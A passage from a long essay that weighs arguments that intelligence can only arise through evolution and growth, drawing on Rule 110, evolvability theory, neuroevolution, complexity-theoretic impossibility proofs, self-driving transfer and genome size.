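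| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, 01101110, is 110 in binary, which gives the rule its name.

Start with one black cell in an endless white row. For the white cell to its left, the three colours are 001, so it turns black. For the black cell itself they are 010, so it stays black. For the white cell to its right they are 100, so it stays white, as do all the cells further away. The next row therefore has two black cells, and the same steps give three in the row after that. The middle one of those three has black neighbours on both sides (111) and turns white, which leaves 1101. The first eight rows are:

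```
row 0          1
row 1         11
row 2        111
row 3       1101
row 4      11111
row 5     110001
row 6    1110011
row 7   11010111
```

The pattern grows leftwards by one cell per row, and after a few hundred rows it is a jumble of triangles and stripes.

Matthew Cook, who worked for the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram in the 1990s, proved in a paper published in 2004 that Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can. The main step is to make Rule 110 imitate a very simple machine called a cyclic tag system, which has a string of 1s and 0s and a list of shorter strings that it cycles through in order. At each step the machine deletes the first symbol of its string. If that symbol was a 1, it adds the current item on the list to the end of the string, and if it was a 0, it adds nothing. For example, if the string is 10 and the list is 01 and 1, the machine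 first deletes the 1 and adds 01, which leaves 001. Then it deletes a 0 and adds nothing, which leaves 01. Cook showed that with suitable lists such machines can imitate others that mathematicians already knew could carry out any computation.

Cook built one inside Rule 110 using a repeating background pattern, 14 cells wide, on which small disturbances can travel. Each kind of disturbance moves at a fixed speed or stays still. When two meet, they may pass through each other, change or vanish. Stationary disturbances represent the symbols of the string, and a stream of disturbances moving in from the right represents the list. When the front of a list item reaches the first symbol, the collision destroys the symbol. If the symbol was a 1, the item continues across the string, and if it was a 0, the debris destroys the item. A second stream, from the left, stops the items that get across and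 turns them into new symbols at the far end.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Because Rule 110 can run every program, no method can determine, for every starting row, whether a given arrangement of cells will ever appear.

Hiesinger makes a stronger claim in the interview, that no mathematics could give row 1,000 without growing all the rows before it. Cook's proof concerns questions about an unlimited future, not a fixed row like this one. A computer can reach row 1,000 from a single black cell by filling in about 500,000 cells, which takes a fraction of a second. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods gave Hiesinger some support in 2006 on the separate question of whether a much faster method exists. They proved that if many processors could be used to predict Rule 110 drastically faster from any starting row, they could also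 speed up every problem that computers can solve in reasonable time. Most computer scientists think that is impossible. But some starting rows are easy to predict. Wolfram found that the pattern from a single black cell settles after 2,780 steps into behaviour that repeats every 240 steps, although Hiesinger says it never repeats.

### Trial, training and copying

Even if growing a brain is the only way to find out what a genome produces, a designer could still grow one and look. Turing showed that no single method can predict what every program will do, but programmers still write programs they understand and test the rest. Rule 110 is itself a program, so it can't be an example of something computers can't do.

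Trial and error, a form of selection, works on cellular automata. A notebook on Wolfram's site describes a search for a rule whose pattern reaches a chosen length and then stops. The search starts with a rule that produces nothing and changes one entry at random. It runs the new rule from a single coloured cell, keeps the change if the pattern is at least as long as before, and repeats. The search found a pattern of length 50, though nobody had calculated which rule would produce it.

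Training can find growth rules too. *Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis* describes cells on a grid that all follow one update rule, much as the cells of a body share one genome. Each cell has numbers for its colour, a number that marks it as living or dead, and several more with no preset meaning, which the rule can use, perhaps as an animal's cells use chemical signals. Gradient descent adjusts the rule until the cells grow into a picture the researchers chose. The researchers work backwards from the result they want to a rule that grows it, which Hiesinger argues nobody can do for a brain.

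Researchers at Cognizant, a technology company, report a step from pictures towards brains, which are far more complex. They trained a similar model to reproduce data on where nerve fibres run in the mouse brain, then compared the model's internal states with the genes that are active in the same places. The model reproduces wiring data, but it doesn't behave like a mouse. Its target was also a real brain, so much of the design came from evolution. Even so, engineers can copy what evolution has produced without having to predict anything.

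Hiesinger himself accepts that people can run growth and selection on computers. In the interview he describes an artificial genome, perhaps of a few dozen genes, that goes through a few hundred rounds in which the genes switch one another on and off. The result sets the weights of a neural network, which then tries to find its way through a maze, for example. If the network does well, the program keeps more of the genome, and if not, it mutates more. Hiesinger's objection is practical, because adding growth takes orders of magnitude more computing than ordinary training and, at the time of the interview, had never produced better results. He said in TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* that nobody had yet shown what such evolution could produce that deep learning could not, though new kinds of computer might change that.

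He still insists that there are no shortcuts to the specifically human kind of intelligence. He considers "human-level" a nonsensical phrase, because a level measures performance at some task. He accepts that a machine could be more intelligent than a human in many other ways. Most engineers want a machine that can do what people do and don't mind if it does so differently.

Hiesinger thinks that even a copy of human intelligence would need every molecule of the original, but one of his own examples makes this less certain. In young flies, experimenters can kill half the cells in part of the developing visual system, and the remaining cells spread out and form one that looks normal. This shows that growth can reach much the same result by different routes, and such a process may be easier to imitate than one in which every detail matters. However, the experiment doesn't show that a builder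 could leave out any genes or proteins, because the surviving cells still have them all.

### The uses of a screwdriver

An automaton has a fixed set of possible states, even if nobody can say which it will reach. In *A third transition in science?* (2023), the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli argue that evolution has no such fixed set. Their argument concerns affordances, the possibilities for action that an object or situation offers to a particular agent. A horizontal surface, for instance, offers a person somewhere to sit.

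Evolution can make use of affordances without anyone noticing them. Feathers that once kept animals warm later helped them fly. The swim bladder, which helps a fish stay at a given depth, probably began as a lung that had taken in some water. Kauffman and Roli argue that nobody could have listed all such new uses in advance, and they give a screwdriver as an example. You can use it to turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. You can also tie it to a stick to spear fish, or rent the spear to local fishermen. In 1690 nobody could have used one to short an electrical connection, because the uses depend on what else exists, as well as on what the user wants and can do. One use also doesn't imply another. Knowing that an engine block works as a paperweight wouldn't let anyone deduce that it can crack coconuts.

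So there is no complete list of the uses of a screwdriver. Kauffman and Roli then turn to set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, in which two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members. If nobody can list the uses of a screwdriver or of an engine block, they argue, nobody can prove whether the two collections are the same, and so the uses don't form sets. Without sets there are no numbers to describe how new uses arise, and so no equations. They conclude that organisms can't be computers in Turing's sense and that general artificial intelligence is "ruled out". For this last step they cite their 2022 work with the biologist Johannes Jaeger, in which they argued that only organisms can exploit new affordances.

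Kauffman and Roli call this a conceptual demonstration and doubt that a formal proof is possible. Such a proof would apparently have to use set theory to show that set theory doesn't apply.

Surely nobody can predict what evolution will have produced 400 million years from now, but it is less clear why a builder of intelligent machines would need to. Engineers built the telephone even though nobody could have listed all its uses.

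The step about set theory is the weakest. Mathematicians often reason about sets that nobody can list. For example, Turing's result implies that no method can list all the programs that run forever, but those programs form a set, and mathematicians prove theorems about it. The rule about identical sets defines what it is for two sets to be the same, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find out whether they are.

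Neither people nor machines can list all the uses of a screwdriver. People find new uses when they need them, so the lack of a list can't by itself explain why people could do this and programs could not. A program could even list every use that can be described in 200 letters by listing all the strings of that length, since there are only finitely many. Almost all of them would be gibberish, and the hard part would be picking out the few that would help someone with a wet painting and nowhere to put it.

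### Knowing what matters

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) is about how organisms pick out what matters. It distinguishes small worlds from large ones. In a small world, such as a game of chess, someone has already settled what the pieces are, what can happen and what counts as success. An organism lives in a large world, where clear signals are rare and it has to define most problems before it can solve them.

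The same surroundings can affect different creatures in different ways. A paramecium, a single-celled animal, is so small that water is like syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through. The water's thickness barely affects a porpoise, but a porpoise needs a streamlined shape. No one could tell from a description of the water alone which of its properties matters to a given animal.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that a program has only a small world. Its programmers have fixed the symbols it works with, so it can solve only the problems its code contains, explicitly or implicitly. An organism has its own goals because it can die, and those goals determine what is relevant to it. Its goals, possible actions and the affordances around it also define one another. For example, a sheet of plywood is a shelter only for someone who wants to stay dry and can crawl under it, and finding the shelter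 may change what that person wants next. Since none of the three comes first, Jaeger and colleagues think no algorithm can fully capture the process.

This accurately describes a chess program, and it explains why engineers have often found it easier to make machines that win games than machines that tidy kitchens. It describes a robot with cameras less well. The robot's code is a formal system, but the light reaching its cameras comes from the same large world that animals live in. An animal's nerve cells also follow fixed physical laws, yet nobody infers that the animal can deal only with a world of electrical pulses.

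The word "implicitly" also makes the argument hard to test. If a robot found a use for a screwdriver that nobody had thought of, a defender could say that the use was implicit in its code and training. By that standard, everything a crow does is implicit in its genes, body and past. Mutual dependence does not put a process beyond computers either, since they routinely simulate foxes and rabbits whose numbers depend on each other. A better reason to think a process is beyond computers would be that it produces wholly new goals and actions that no programmer could have provided for, but this repeats the screwdriver argument.

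Jaeger and colleagues also reject the principle from which Deutsch derives the possibility of AGI, that a general-purpose computer can imitate any physical process. They object that physical processes are generally not made of separate steps and are rarely as predictable as algorithms, and that Turing's theory was meant to describe a person doing a calculation by rote, not the brain or the rest of nature. They accept that programs can approximate physical and mental processes, but not that the processes themselves are computations. An engineer can agree with this, because if an approximation of a good mechanic repairs cars as well as the mechanic does, the only remaining disagreement is about whether to call it intelligent.

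Engineers can also take some encouragement from how Jaeger and colleagues describe relevance. They compare the process to natural selection, with an organism trying competing strategies and switching between them as it goes. Computers can also run competitions between strategies. Jaeger and colleagues would reply that a programmer has to specify the strategies and the scoring. That is true of most existing programs, but a general proof would also have to cover programs that change their own strategies and scoring in response to what happens to them.

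### Bets on an unknown future

The strict selection view relies on Knightian uncertainty: nobody could have listed the dangers that shaped animals, so nobody could simulate them. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) draw a much milder conclusion from the same kind of uncertainty. They think machine learning largely ignores it and engineers could change that.

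The economist Milton Friedman rejected the distinction between risk and Knightian uncertainty because, he argued, we may treat people as if they gave a probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues reply by asking how a caveman would estimate the year someone would invent the graphics chip. Setting aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of" gives no guidance on what to do when it happens. Some policies are still safer than others. An aircraft with spare fuel can cope with more surprises than one with just enough to reach its destination, even if nobody can predict what they will be.

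A trained network gives an answer in any situation, including ones unlike anything in its training. Lehman and colleagues imagine a network that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by their size and thickness. If the measurements of a new species fall between those of several edible ones, the network will probably classify it as edible, whereas a sensible person would leave it alone because it is unfamiliar and a mistake could be fatal.

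They trace this weakness to the usual method of machine learning, which they call anticipate-and-train. Engineers collect problems, add whatever variations they can think of, train one system until it does well, and release it into a world that goes on changing. The mathematics of reinforcement learning also tends to hide distant dangers. The system usually learns to maximise a discounted total of its rewards:

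total = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps later counts for about 37% of its value, and one 1,000 steps later for about 0.004%, so a catastrophe that far off hardly affects what the system learns. Evolution does not discount distant events in this way. Trilobites flourished for over 200 million years and then died out, partly because early jawed fish fed and swam better.

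Lehman and colleagues call evolution's method diversify-and-filter, and they name four mechanisms that make it robust:

- Lineages have to persist for very long periods, so those that can't cope with surprises disappear.
- Life keeps diversifying, and each kind of organism amounts to a different bet on what the future will be like.
- Each new adaptation changes the surroundings of other species and tests them in ways they haven't met before. Tall trees, for example, created an opportunity for giraffes.
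- Mutation can change any part of an organism, including how its brain develops and how it learns, so evolution isn't committed to a single design.

Lehman and colleagues' main example is the zebra mussel, which crossed from Europe to the Great Lakes in the ballast tanks of ships in the late 1980s. None of its ancestors had lived there, but it spread rapidly, outcompeted native species and clogged water intake pipes. They consider this amazingly robust by the standards of robotics.

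The example is less impressive than it looks, because the Great Lakes offered the mussel much the same fresh water, plankton and hard surfaces to cling to as its home waters. We also hear mostly about the species that spread, since those that died after the ships emptied their tanks attract little attention. When the world changes drastically, most species fail, as they did after the asteroid impact. Life as a whole survived because it was so varied. Engineers usually want a single machine that doesn't break down, and a method that works by letting most of its products fail is a wasteful way to get one.

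The body also uses selection within a single lifetime to deal with what it cannot foresee. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) describes how the immune system shuffles pieces of DNA to produce an enormous variety of cells. The cells that happen to recognise an invader then multiply, so the immune system can respond to substances that neither the person nor any ancestor has met. Hamidi and Deacon agree with Lehman and colleagues that adaptation needs this kind of diversity as well as optimisation, and they note that some algorithms already combine the two.

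Lehman and colleagues say that they are "not skeptics of algorithmic intelligence" and that nothing in principle prevents machine learning from adopting diversify-and-filter. Their account of evolution also weakens the strict selection view's premise about uncertainty. Evolution produced varied organisms, and those that coped with unforeseen events survived, without any calculation of the odds. Engineers could likewise expose varied machines to real conditions and keep the designs that cope with surprises, without having to quantify the dangers.

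### Driving in another country

In January 2025, Lehman and colleagues used driving to show how far machines were from this kind of robustness. People who have driven only in the United States rent cars in Britain and manage, if uncomfortably, but the researchers thought it "exceedingly ambitious" to expect the same of a self-driving system trained only on American data.

The closest test went in the opposite direction. Wayve, a British company, took a model that had learned to drive in the UK and tried it on American roads without any American training. According to company figures in EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, it did worse than at home at first, but its performance was five times better after 100 hours of American data and 40 times better after 500. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that by then, eight weeks into the data collection, the model was approaching its British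 standard.

This supports Lehman and colleagues on the narrow point, since the untrained transfer went badly. Five hundred hours is also 25 times as long as LeCun says an adolescent needs to learn to drive in the first place. But ordinary training on those 500 hours of data nearly closed the gap within two months, with no selection among living things, so the difference looks like one of degree.

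Wayve has since made larger claims. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes one model that drove in 90 cities on three continents in 90 days without retraining. By 2026 the figure was more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan, according to a Wayve funding announcement carried by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. Wayve calls this "zero-shot" driving, meaning that it did not fine-tune the model for each city. But the training data came from over 70 countries, so the model had probably seen plenty of traffic on both sides of the road. Its success in a new city is therefore weak evidence of how a system trained in one country would do in another.

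Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, trained its system for London before letting it drive autonomously there. Waymo (2026) says that local drivers first drove tens of thousands of miles in the city manually, and that its engineers then trained the system in a simulated London. Autonomous driving began in April with a specialist behind the wheel. Waymo is making similar preparations in Japan, where the launch depends on further testing and official approval, according to its *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* (2026).

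Wayve's service in London, which it runs with Uber, also started cautiously. Ziady (2026), in *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London*, reported in June that Wayve had been testing in the city since 2018, that trained drivers would supervise the first rides and that there was no strict timetable for removing them. By early September, Wayve had opened these supervised rides to the public (Wayve, 2026). So even in its home country, after eight years of testing, the company was not yet ready to carry passengers without a supervising driver.

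The comparison with human tourists is a little unfair to the machines. An American who lands at Heathrow already knows that the British drive on the left, and has probably seen it in films. A system trained only on American roads doesn't know this unless an engineer supplies the information. Driving on the left also isn't a case of Knightian uncertainty, because the rules are published. Two of the other cases that Lehman and colleagues mention come closer: a trailer carrying traffic lights, which a car should ignore, and a plastic bag blowing across the road. People handle such things without having practised them. Engineers can add each one to the training data once they have heard of it, but by then it is no longer unforeseen.

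## What mathematics says about selection and learning

Engineers train self-driving cars on examples, whereas evolution shaped animals by selection. If selection could produce abilities that no kind of learning can, that would be a mathematical argument for the view that intelligence can only be selected. Computer scientists have been able to study this question since 2007, when Leslie Valiant of Harvard proposed a model of evolution precise enough to prove theorems about.

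### Valiant's model of evolution

In Valiant's model, a situation is a list of n yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a shadow is passing or whether it is raining. The organism responds to each situation with +1 (freeze, say) or −1 (carry on). An ideal function f gives the best response to every situation, and the organism's own function r scores higher the more often it agrees with f:

performance of r = average of f(x) × r(x) over the situations x that occur

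This is the share of situations in which the organism responds correctly minus the share in which it doesn't. A perfect organism scores 1, and one that tosses a coin scores about 0. Each generation has three steps:

1. A mutation procedure produces a limited number of variants of the current organism.
2. Each variant goes through a limited number of random situations, which give an estimate of its performance.
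3. If any variants do clearly better than the current organism, one of them replaces it. If none does, a variant that does about equally well replaces it.

A family of functions is evolvable if a single mutation procedure can get arbitrarily close to whichever member of the family is ideal, using a feasible number of generations, variants and trials. "Feasible" means these numbers grow no faster than a fixed power of n and of the accuracy required. For n = 100, n³ is a million, but 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Without such a limit the model would be uninformative, because chance alone can produce anything in unlimited time.

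Feldman proved in 2008 that evolvability in this model is equivalent to a restricted kind of learning, a result he describes in *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011). An ordinary learner receives individual examples, each consisting of a situation and the right response. A learner that uses statistical queries can obtain only averages over such examples, with a small error. Feldman's restricted learner can obtain only one kind of average, which measures how well a chosen function agrees with the right responses. He calls a request for this average a correlational statistical query.

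Anything evolvable is also learnable, and this half of the equivalence is easy to see. A computer that has examples can simulate evolution by producing variants, scoring them on the examples and keeping one that scores well. *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013) gives short proofs for learning from examples and for learning from statistical queries.

Feldman also showed how evolution could imitate any learner that uses only his restricted questions. The organism carries a record of past answers, its variants test the next question, and the variant that survives carries the new answer. In *Evolving a Vector Space with any Generating Set*, Nock and Nielsen (2017) point out that in such schemes the record grows with every generation, each mutation takes a lot of computing, and evolution sometimes has to erase the record and start again. They prove that a much simpler scheme also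 works for organisms whose traits are weighted sums of basic functions. Each mutation adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and the organism gets within ε of its target in roughly 1/ε² generations.

Feldman's equivalence may therefore overstate what natural selection can do, since no animal is known to evolve by keeping such a record. But the easy half of the equivalence is enough to answer the question about selection and learning, because it shows that a program could learn from examples anything that evolves in this model.

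### Conjunctions and parity functions

A conjunction is a rule that requires several conditions at once. Suppose the ideal rule is to freeze if a shadow passes and there is no cover nearby, whether or not it is raining. Shadow, cover and rain can each be present or absent, which gives eight possible situations. For simplicity, we assume they are equally common.

| The animal freezes | Right responses | Performance |
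|---|---|---|
| always | 2 of 8 | −0.5 |
| if it is raining | 4 of 8 | 0 |
| if a shadow passes | 6 of 8 | 0.5 |
| if a shadow passes and it is raining | 6 of 8 | 0.5 |
| if a shadow passes and there is no cover | 8 of 8 | 1 |

An animal that always freezes can improve by freezing only when there is a shadow, and then improve again by freezing only when there is a shadow and no cover. Valiant proved that mutations that add, drop or swap a condition find the ideal conjunction (a rule whose conditions must all hold) in a feasible number of generations when all situations are equally common.

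A parity function depends on whether the number of relevant conditions that hold is odd or even. Suppose the animal should freeze if a shadow passes or there is no cover, but not both. An animal now scores 0 whether it always freezes, freezes at shadows, freezes when there is no cover, or freezes in the rain. Responding to just one of the two relevant conditions is no better than responding to an irrelevant one, so selection cannot favour any of these rules over the others.

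With three conditions, some variants would still give a hint, such as an animal that freezes unless both conditions hold, which scores 0.5. Such hints become useless as the number of conditions grows. The squares of any function's correlations with all the parity functions add up to at most 1, so it can have a correlation of 0.01 or more with at most 10,000 of them. With 100 conditions there are about 10³⁰ parity functions, so a variant will almost always have a correlation below 0.01 with the right one.

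A learner with examples can use algebra to work out which conditions are relevant. Suppose an animal should freeze when an odd number of the relevant conditions hold, and carry on otherwise. Let a be 1 if the shadow is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and define b and c the same way for the lack of cover and the rain. If the animal should carry on when all three conditions hold, a + b + c is even. If it should also carry on when only the first two hold, a + b is even, so c is 0. If it should freeze when only the last two hold, b + c is odd, so b is 1, and a is also 1 because a + b is even. With 100 conditions, slightly more than 100 examples are usually enough, and a computer can solve the equations in a fraction of a second.

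So some things, such as parity functions, are learnable but not evolvable. This gives present machines little advantage over evolution, because neural network training also relies mostly on averages and also works poorly on large parity functions. The method that succeeds is algebra, which people invented, so evolution reached parity functions only indirectly, by producing people who could find them.

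Even conjunctions can be hard to evolve. Feldman proved in 2011 that long conjunctions aren't evolvable if the same mutation procedure has to work regardless of how often each situation occurs, and if fitness depends only on whether each response is right or wrong. They become evolvable if responses can take intermediate values and fitness depends on the square of the error. Feldman considers intermediate values realistic for many traits, since a cell can make more or less of a protein. With squared errors, evolution can reach everything learnable from statistical queries of any kind. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (Feldman, 2010) describes a large class of evolutionary algorithms that use squared errors and whose performance never drops.

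### A fixed target and a given measure of fitness

Valiant's model has a fixed ideal function and a score that measures closeness to it. In nature, nobody computes a score, and the ideal changes because an animal's best response depends on its predators, which are also evolving.

Mathematicians can relax the first assumption. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) proves that Feldman's equivalence still holds when the ideal function gradually changes. In *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (2015), Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues simulate larger changes. They evolved a model gene network, which controls how an embryo develops, towards three target patterns in turn. The three targets came from a family of 16 patterns built from the same parts. The researchers tested whether the evolved network could easily produce other patterns in the family, which selection had never favoured.

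In machine learning, the same problem is called overfitting. A network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Engineers reduce overfitting by adding noise to the examples or penalising unnecessary connections. Kouvaris and colleagues found that noisy environments and a cost for connections between genes also made evolution better at meeting new targets. Selection has no foresight in their simulation. Like training a network, it gives good results in a new environment when that environment shares regularities with the old one.

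The second assumption is harder to remove, because a theorem about reaching a goal needs a definition of the goal. Kauffman and Roli think nobody can list all the possible uses of a screwdriver, and they would say the model leaves out what makes evolution creative. The theorems can't refute that objection. But anyone who thinks selection succeeds where all learning fails needs an example from outside these models. It isn't enough that evolution is unpredictable, because programs often are too.

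### Mutation as gradient descent

Valiant's model concerns what selection can reach. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) compares how selection and training change the weights of the same network. In its version of selection, a computer mutates the network by adding a small random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the loss doesn't rise, the computer keeps the mutation. If the loss rises by Δ, the computer keeps the mutation with probability e^(−βΔ), where a larger β means stricter selection, and otherwise restores the old weights and tries again.

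The main result is easiest to follow for a single weight w. Let g be the slope of the loss at w, so a small mutation ε changes the loss by about gε. If the computer kept every mutation, increases and decreases in w would cancel out on average. Instead it keeps all the mutations that lower the loss and rejects a fraction of about βgε of those that raise it, because e^(−z) is close to 1 − z when z is small. The average movement of w comes entirely from these rejections. It equals −βg times the average of ε², counting only the harmful half of the mutations. Since ε² averages σ² overall, the harmful half contributes σ²/2, and so:

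average change in w = −(βσ²/2) × g

This is the rule for gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2. Single runs wander randomly around the average. If the computer never accepts a rise in the loss, the average movement is still downhill, but its length is about 0.4σ however steep the slope is. Engineers use a similar method, clipped gradient descent, to prevent very large steps.

In the one-weight network from the training example above, w was 2 and the slope was −8. With σ = 0.01 and β = 1, the step size is 0.00005, a thousandth of the 0.05 used there. About 1,000 mutations would therefore move the weight, on average, roughly as far as one step of training did. Individual runs would vary widely by chance, typically by about 80% of that distance to either side of the average.

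Whitelam and colleagues derived the rule for any number of weights and any arrangement of units, then tested it. They used mutation and selection to train a network with 90 weights to reproduce a sine wave. The average of 1,000 runs closely followed the path of gradient descent. In a deeper network with 7,489 weights and biases, the average of 100 runs was essentially the same network that gradient descent produced. The results no longer matched when mutations were too large.

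Natural evolution doesn't average over lineages, and the kind studied here is also very simple, with one network at a time, no population, no sex, no change in the network's structure and a given loss. Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated evolutionary methods do not correspond to simple gradient descent. Even so, for small mutations, trial and error amounts to a noisy way of following the slope. Their result therefore makes it hard to argue that training and selection differ in kind merely because one calculates slopes and the other uses trial and error.

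Mutation and selection are also usually a slow way to train a network. In a network with a billion weights, a random mutation moves almost entirely in directions that do not reduce the loss. If selection keeps only the mutations that reduce it, the average progress downhill per mutation tried is about 1/80,000 of the mutation's length. Backpropagation, the standard method, calculates the slope of the loss for all billion weights with a few times the computation needed to run the network once. Mutation has the advantage when nobody can calculate the slopes, and researchers have recently used evolution strategies to adjust even large language models.

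### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

If selection can't do what learning can't, it may be that neither can produce human-like intelligence with feasible resources. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues claim to have proved that learning can't, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest et al., 2024). Their thought experiment gives an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, better conditions than any real engineer has. She can collect as many error-free samples as she likes of situations paired with human responses. She can use any method of machine learning, even one not yet invented, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist.

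Her task also looks easy. She needs a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies:

probability that A's response to s is one a human might give ≥ (number of such responses ÷ number of possible responses) + ε(n)

Here, s is a situation, n is the length of its description, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but not too fast. If 10 of 1,000 possible responses are human-like, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better. Her method can also fail most of the time, as long as it succeeds with reasonable probability.

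The proof relies on a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be NP-hard in 2022. Someone receives sample strings of 0s and 1s, each labeled 0 or 1, and is promised that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to find out which is true. NP-hard means that this is at least as hard as a large class of famous problems for which nobody knows a fast method and most experts think there is none.

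Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for her own task. She could run it on Hirahara's samples and test the resulting programs on fresh ones. If the best program did clearly better than chance, a perfect program must exist; otherwise none does. She would have solved Hirahara's problem quickly, which is supposedly impossible, so she can't have a fast method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that seem human-like only until someone tests them properly.

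In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out a gap in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. The proof assumes that Dr Ingenia's method works on whatever samples Hirahara's problem supplies, but her task only required it to work on samples of human behaviour. A method could do that and still fail on other samples. Van Rooij and colleagues have therefore proved only that no fast method can learn everything a short program could do, and computer scientists had long accepted something similar.

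Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning would also imply that tasks machines can already learn are intractable. Every step of the proof still works if we replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of pictures, yet engineers trained a network to label those photographs in 2012. The proof would even imply that learning to tell whether a picture is mostly bright or mostly dark is intractable.

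Human behaviour, like photographs, is highly structured. Chess players' moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The proof's only restriction on the samples is that some fast process could generate them, which still allows the output of codes designed to be unpredictable. Nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles the output of such a code.

One might object that people can carry out any procedure with pen and paper, including encryption, so some human behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy answers that learning may be easy if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out a secret key, nobody can learn to predict the coded message, but this doesn't prevent anyone from building a machine that can use a key as well as a person can.

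Guerzhoy also argues that any future proof would have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. Image networks do well partly because their structure suits images. A structure that suits human behaviour may or may not exist, and he doesn't claim to have proved that one does.

His objection defeats the proof as it stands, and even a better version would leave a practical question open, because results of this kind describe how the required computation grows as situations become longer, without giving the amount needed for any particular length. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems must fail even their very low standard. That is hard to believe of chatbots, since picking words at random has practically no chance of producing a sensible paragraph. Chatbots may still make many errors that no person would make, but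 the theorem's standard is much lower than human performance.

No repaired version of the proof seems to have appeared since. The latest argument for mathematical impossibility is a different one. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026), Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They stress that these systems are non-ergodic, which roughly means that observing one for a long time doesn't show everything it could do. They also reject the principle that a computer can imitate any physical process, on which Deutsch relies. But animals live in the same world without an accurate model of it. A machine would only need to act well enough, as they do, and it is unclear why its builders would have to model everything to achieve that.

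### Whether the proof would rule out evolution

Brains exist, so some process produced them with the resources available on Earth. If no feasible method could produce human-like behaviour, evolution could not have done so either. Van Rooij and colleagues let Dr Ingenia use any method, so she could simulate selection. In Valiant's model, evolution is a kind of learning, so any family of functions that is infeasible to learn is also infeasible to evolve.

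A defender of the proof could reasonably reply that Dr Ingenia must reproduce a specified target, human behaviour, which can be much harder than producing just any outcome. Evolution had no such target and would have "succeeded" equally well by producing intelligent octopuses or no intelligence at all. But most engineers don't have Dr Ingenia's target either, since they don't mind if a machine does its work in ways that no human would.

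Van Rooij and two of her co-authors had already argued that evolution faces intractable problems. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) consider theories that say evolution gave people simple rules of thumb or specialised mental modules for choosing actions, because calculating the best action would take too long. They prove that finding a suitable set of these rules or modules, as the theories describe it, is itself intractable. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* makes the related point that if fame is a good guide to who wins competitions, then "bet on the famous one" is a good rule, but this doesn't show that evolution would find it.

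These results apply to the general problem, including its hardest cases. Evolution may have faced easier cases, or found solutions that were far from ideal but good enough, and the same may be true for engineers. Since evolution produced human behaviour, that behaviour must have enough structure for blind mutation to make progress, and learning may be able to use the same structure. The selection view needs a proof that rules out design but not evolution, and complexity theory has not provided one.

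### How much a genome can specify

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and can hold at most 2 bits, so the genome holds at most about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them, which is about 16,000 synapses for every bit of genome. Naming the neuron at the far end of one synapse would take about 36 bits, so a full list of the brain's connections would be nearly 600,000 times as long as the genome.

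Much of the genome also seems to do little. In 2014, Chris Rands and colleagues at Oxford compared the DNA of humans and other mammals and estimated that selection preserves only about 8% of the human genome. That leaves around 500 million bits to specify the whole body, including the brain.

Growth and experience must therefore supply most of the detail in a brain. Hiesinger takes this to mean that nobody can skip the growth. This is also encouraging for engineers, because the inherited part of human intelligence is small. The largest version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which at 16 bits each take up about 1,000 times as much space as the entire human genome.

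A small genome can still be hard to find, however. A 256-bit encryption key fits on one line, but no computer could ever guess it. A genome also does nothing without a living cell to read it. So the genome's size limits how much selection had to discover about the brain, but we can infer little from it about how long the search had to take.

In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated how fast natural selection can add information to a genome. If selection spreads a gene variant from one in every 1,000 copies of a gene to all of them, it has picked out one possibility in 1,000, which is worth about 10 bits. Selection works through deaths and failures to breed, and a species can sustain only so many of these per generation. Kimura put the limit at about 0.2 on his scale, which allows 0.29 bits per generation. At one generation a year, the ancestors of today's higher organisms would have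 gained on the order of 100 million bits, or about 12 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began.

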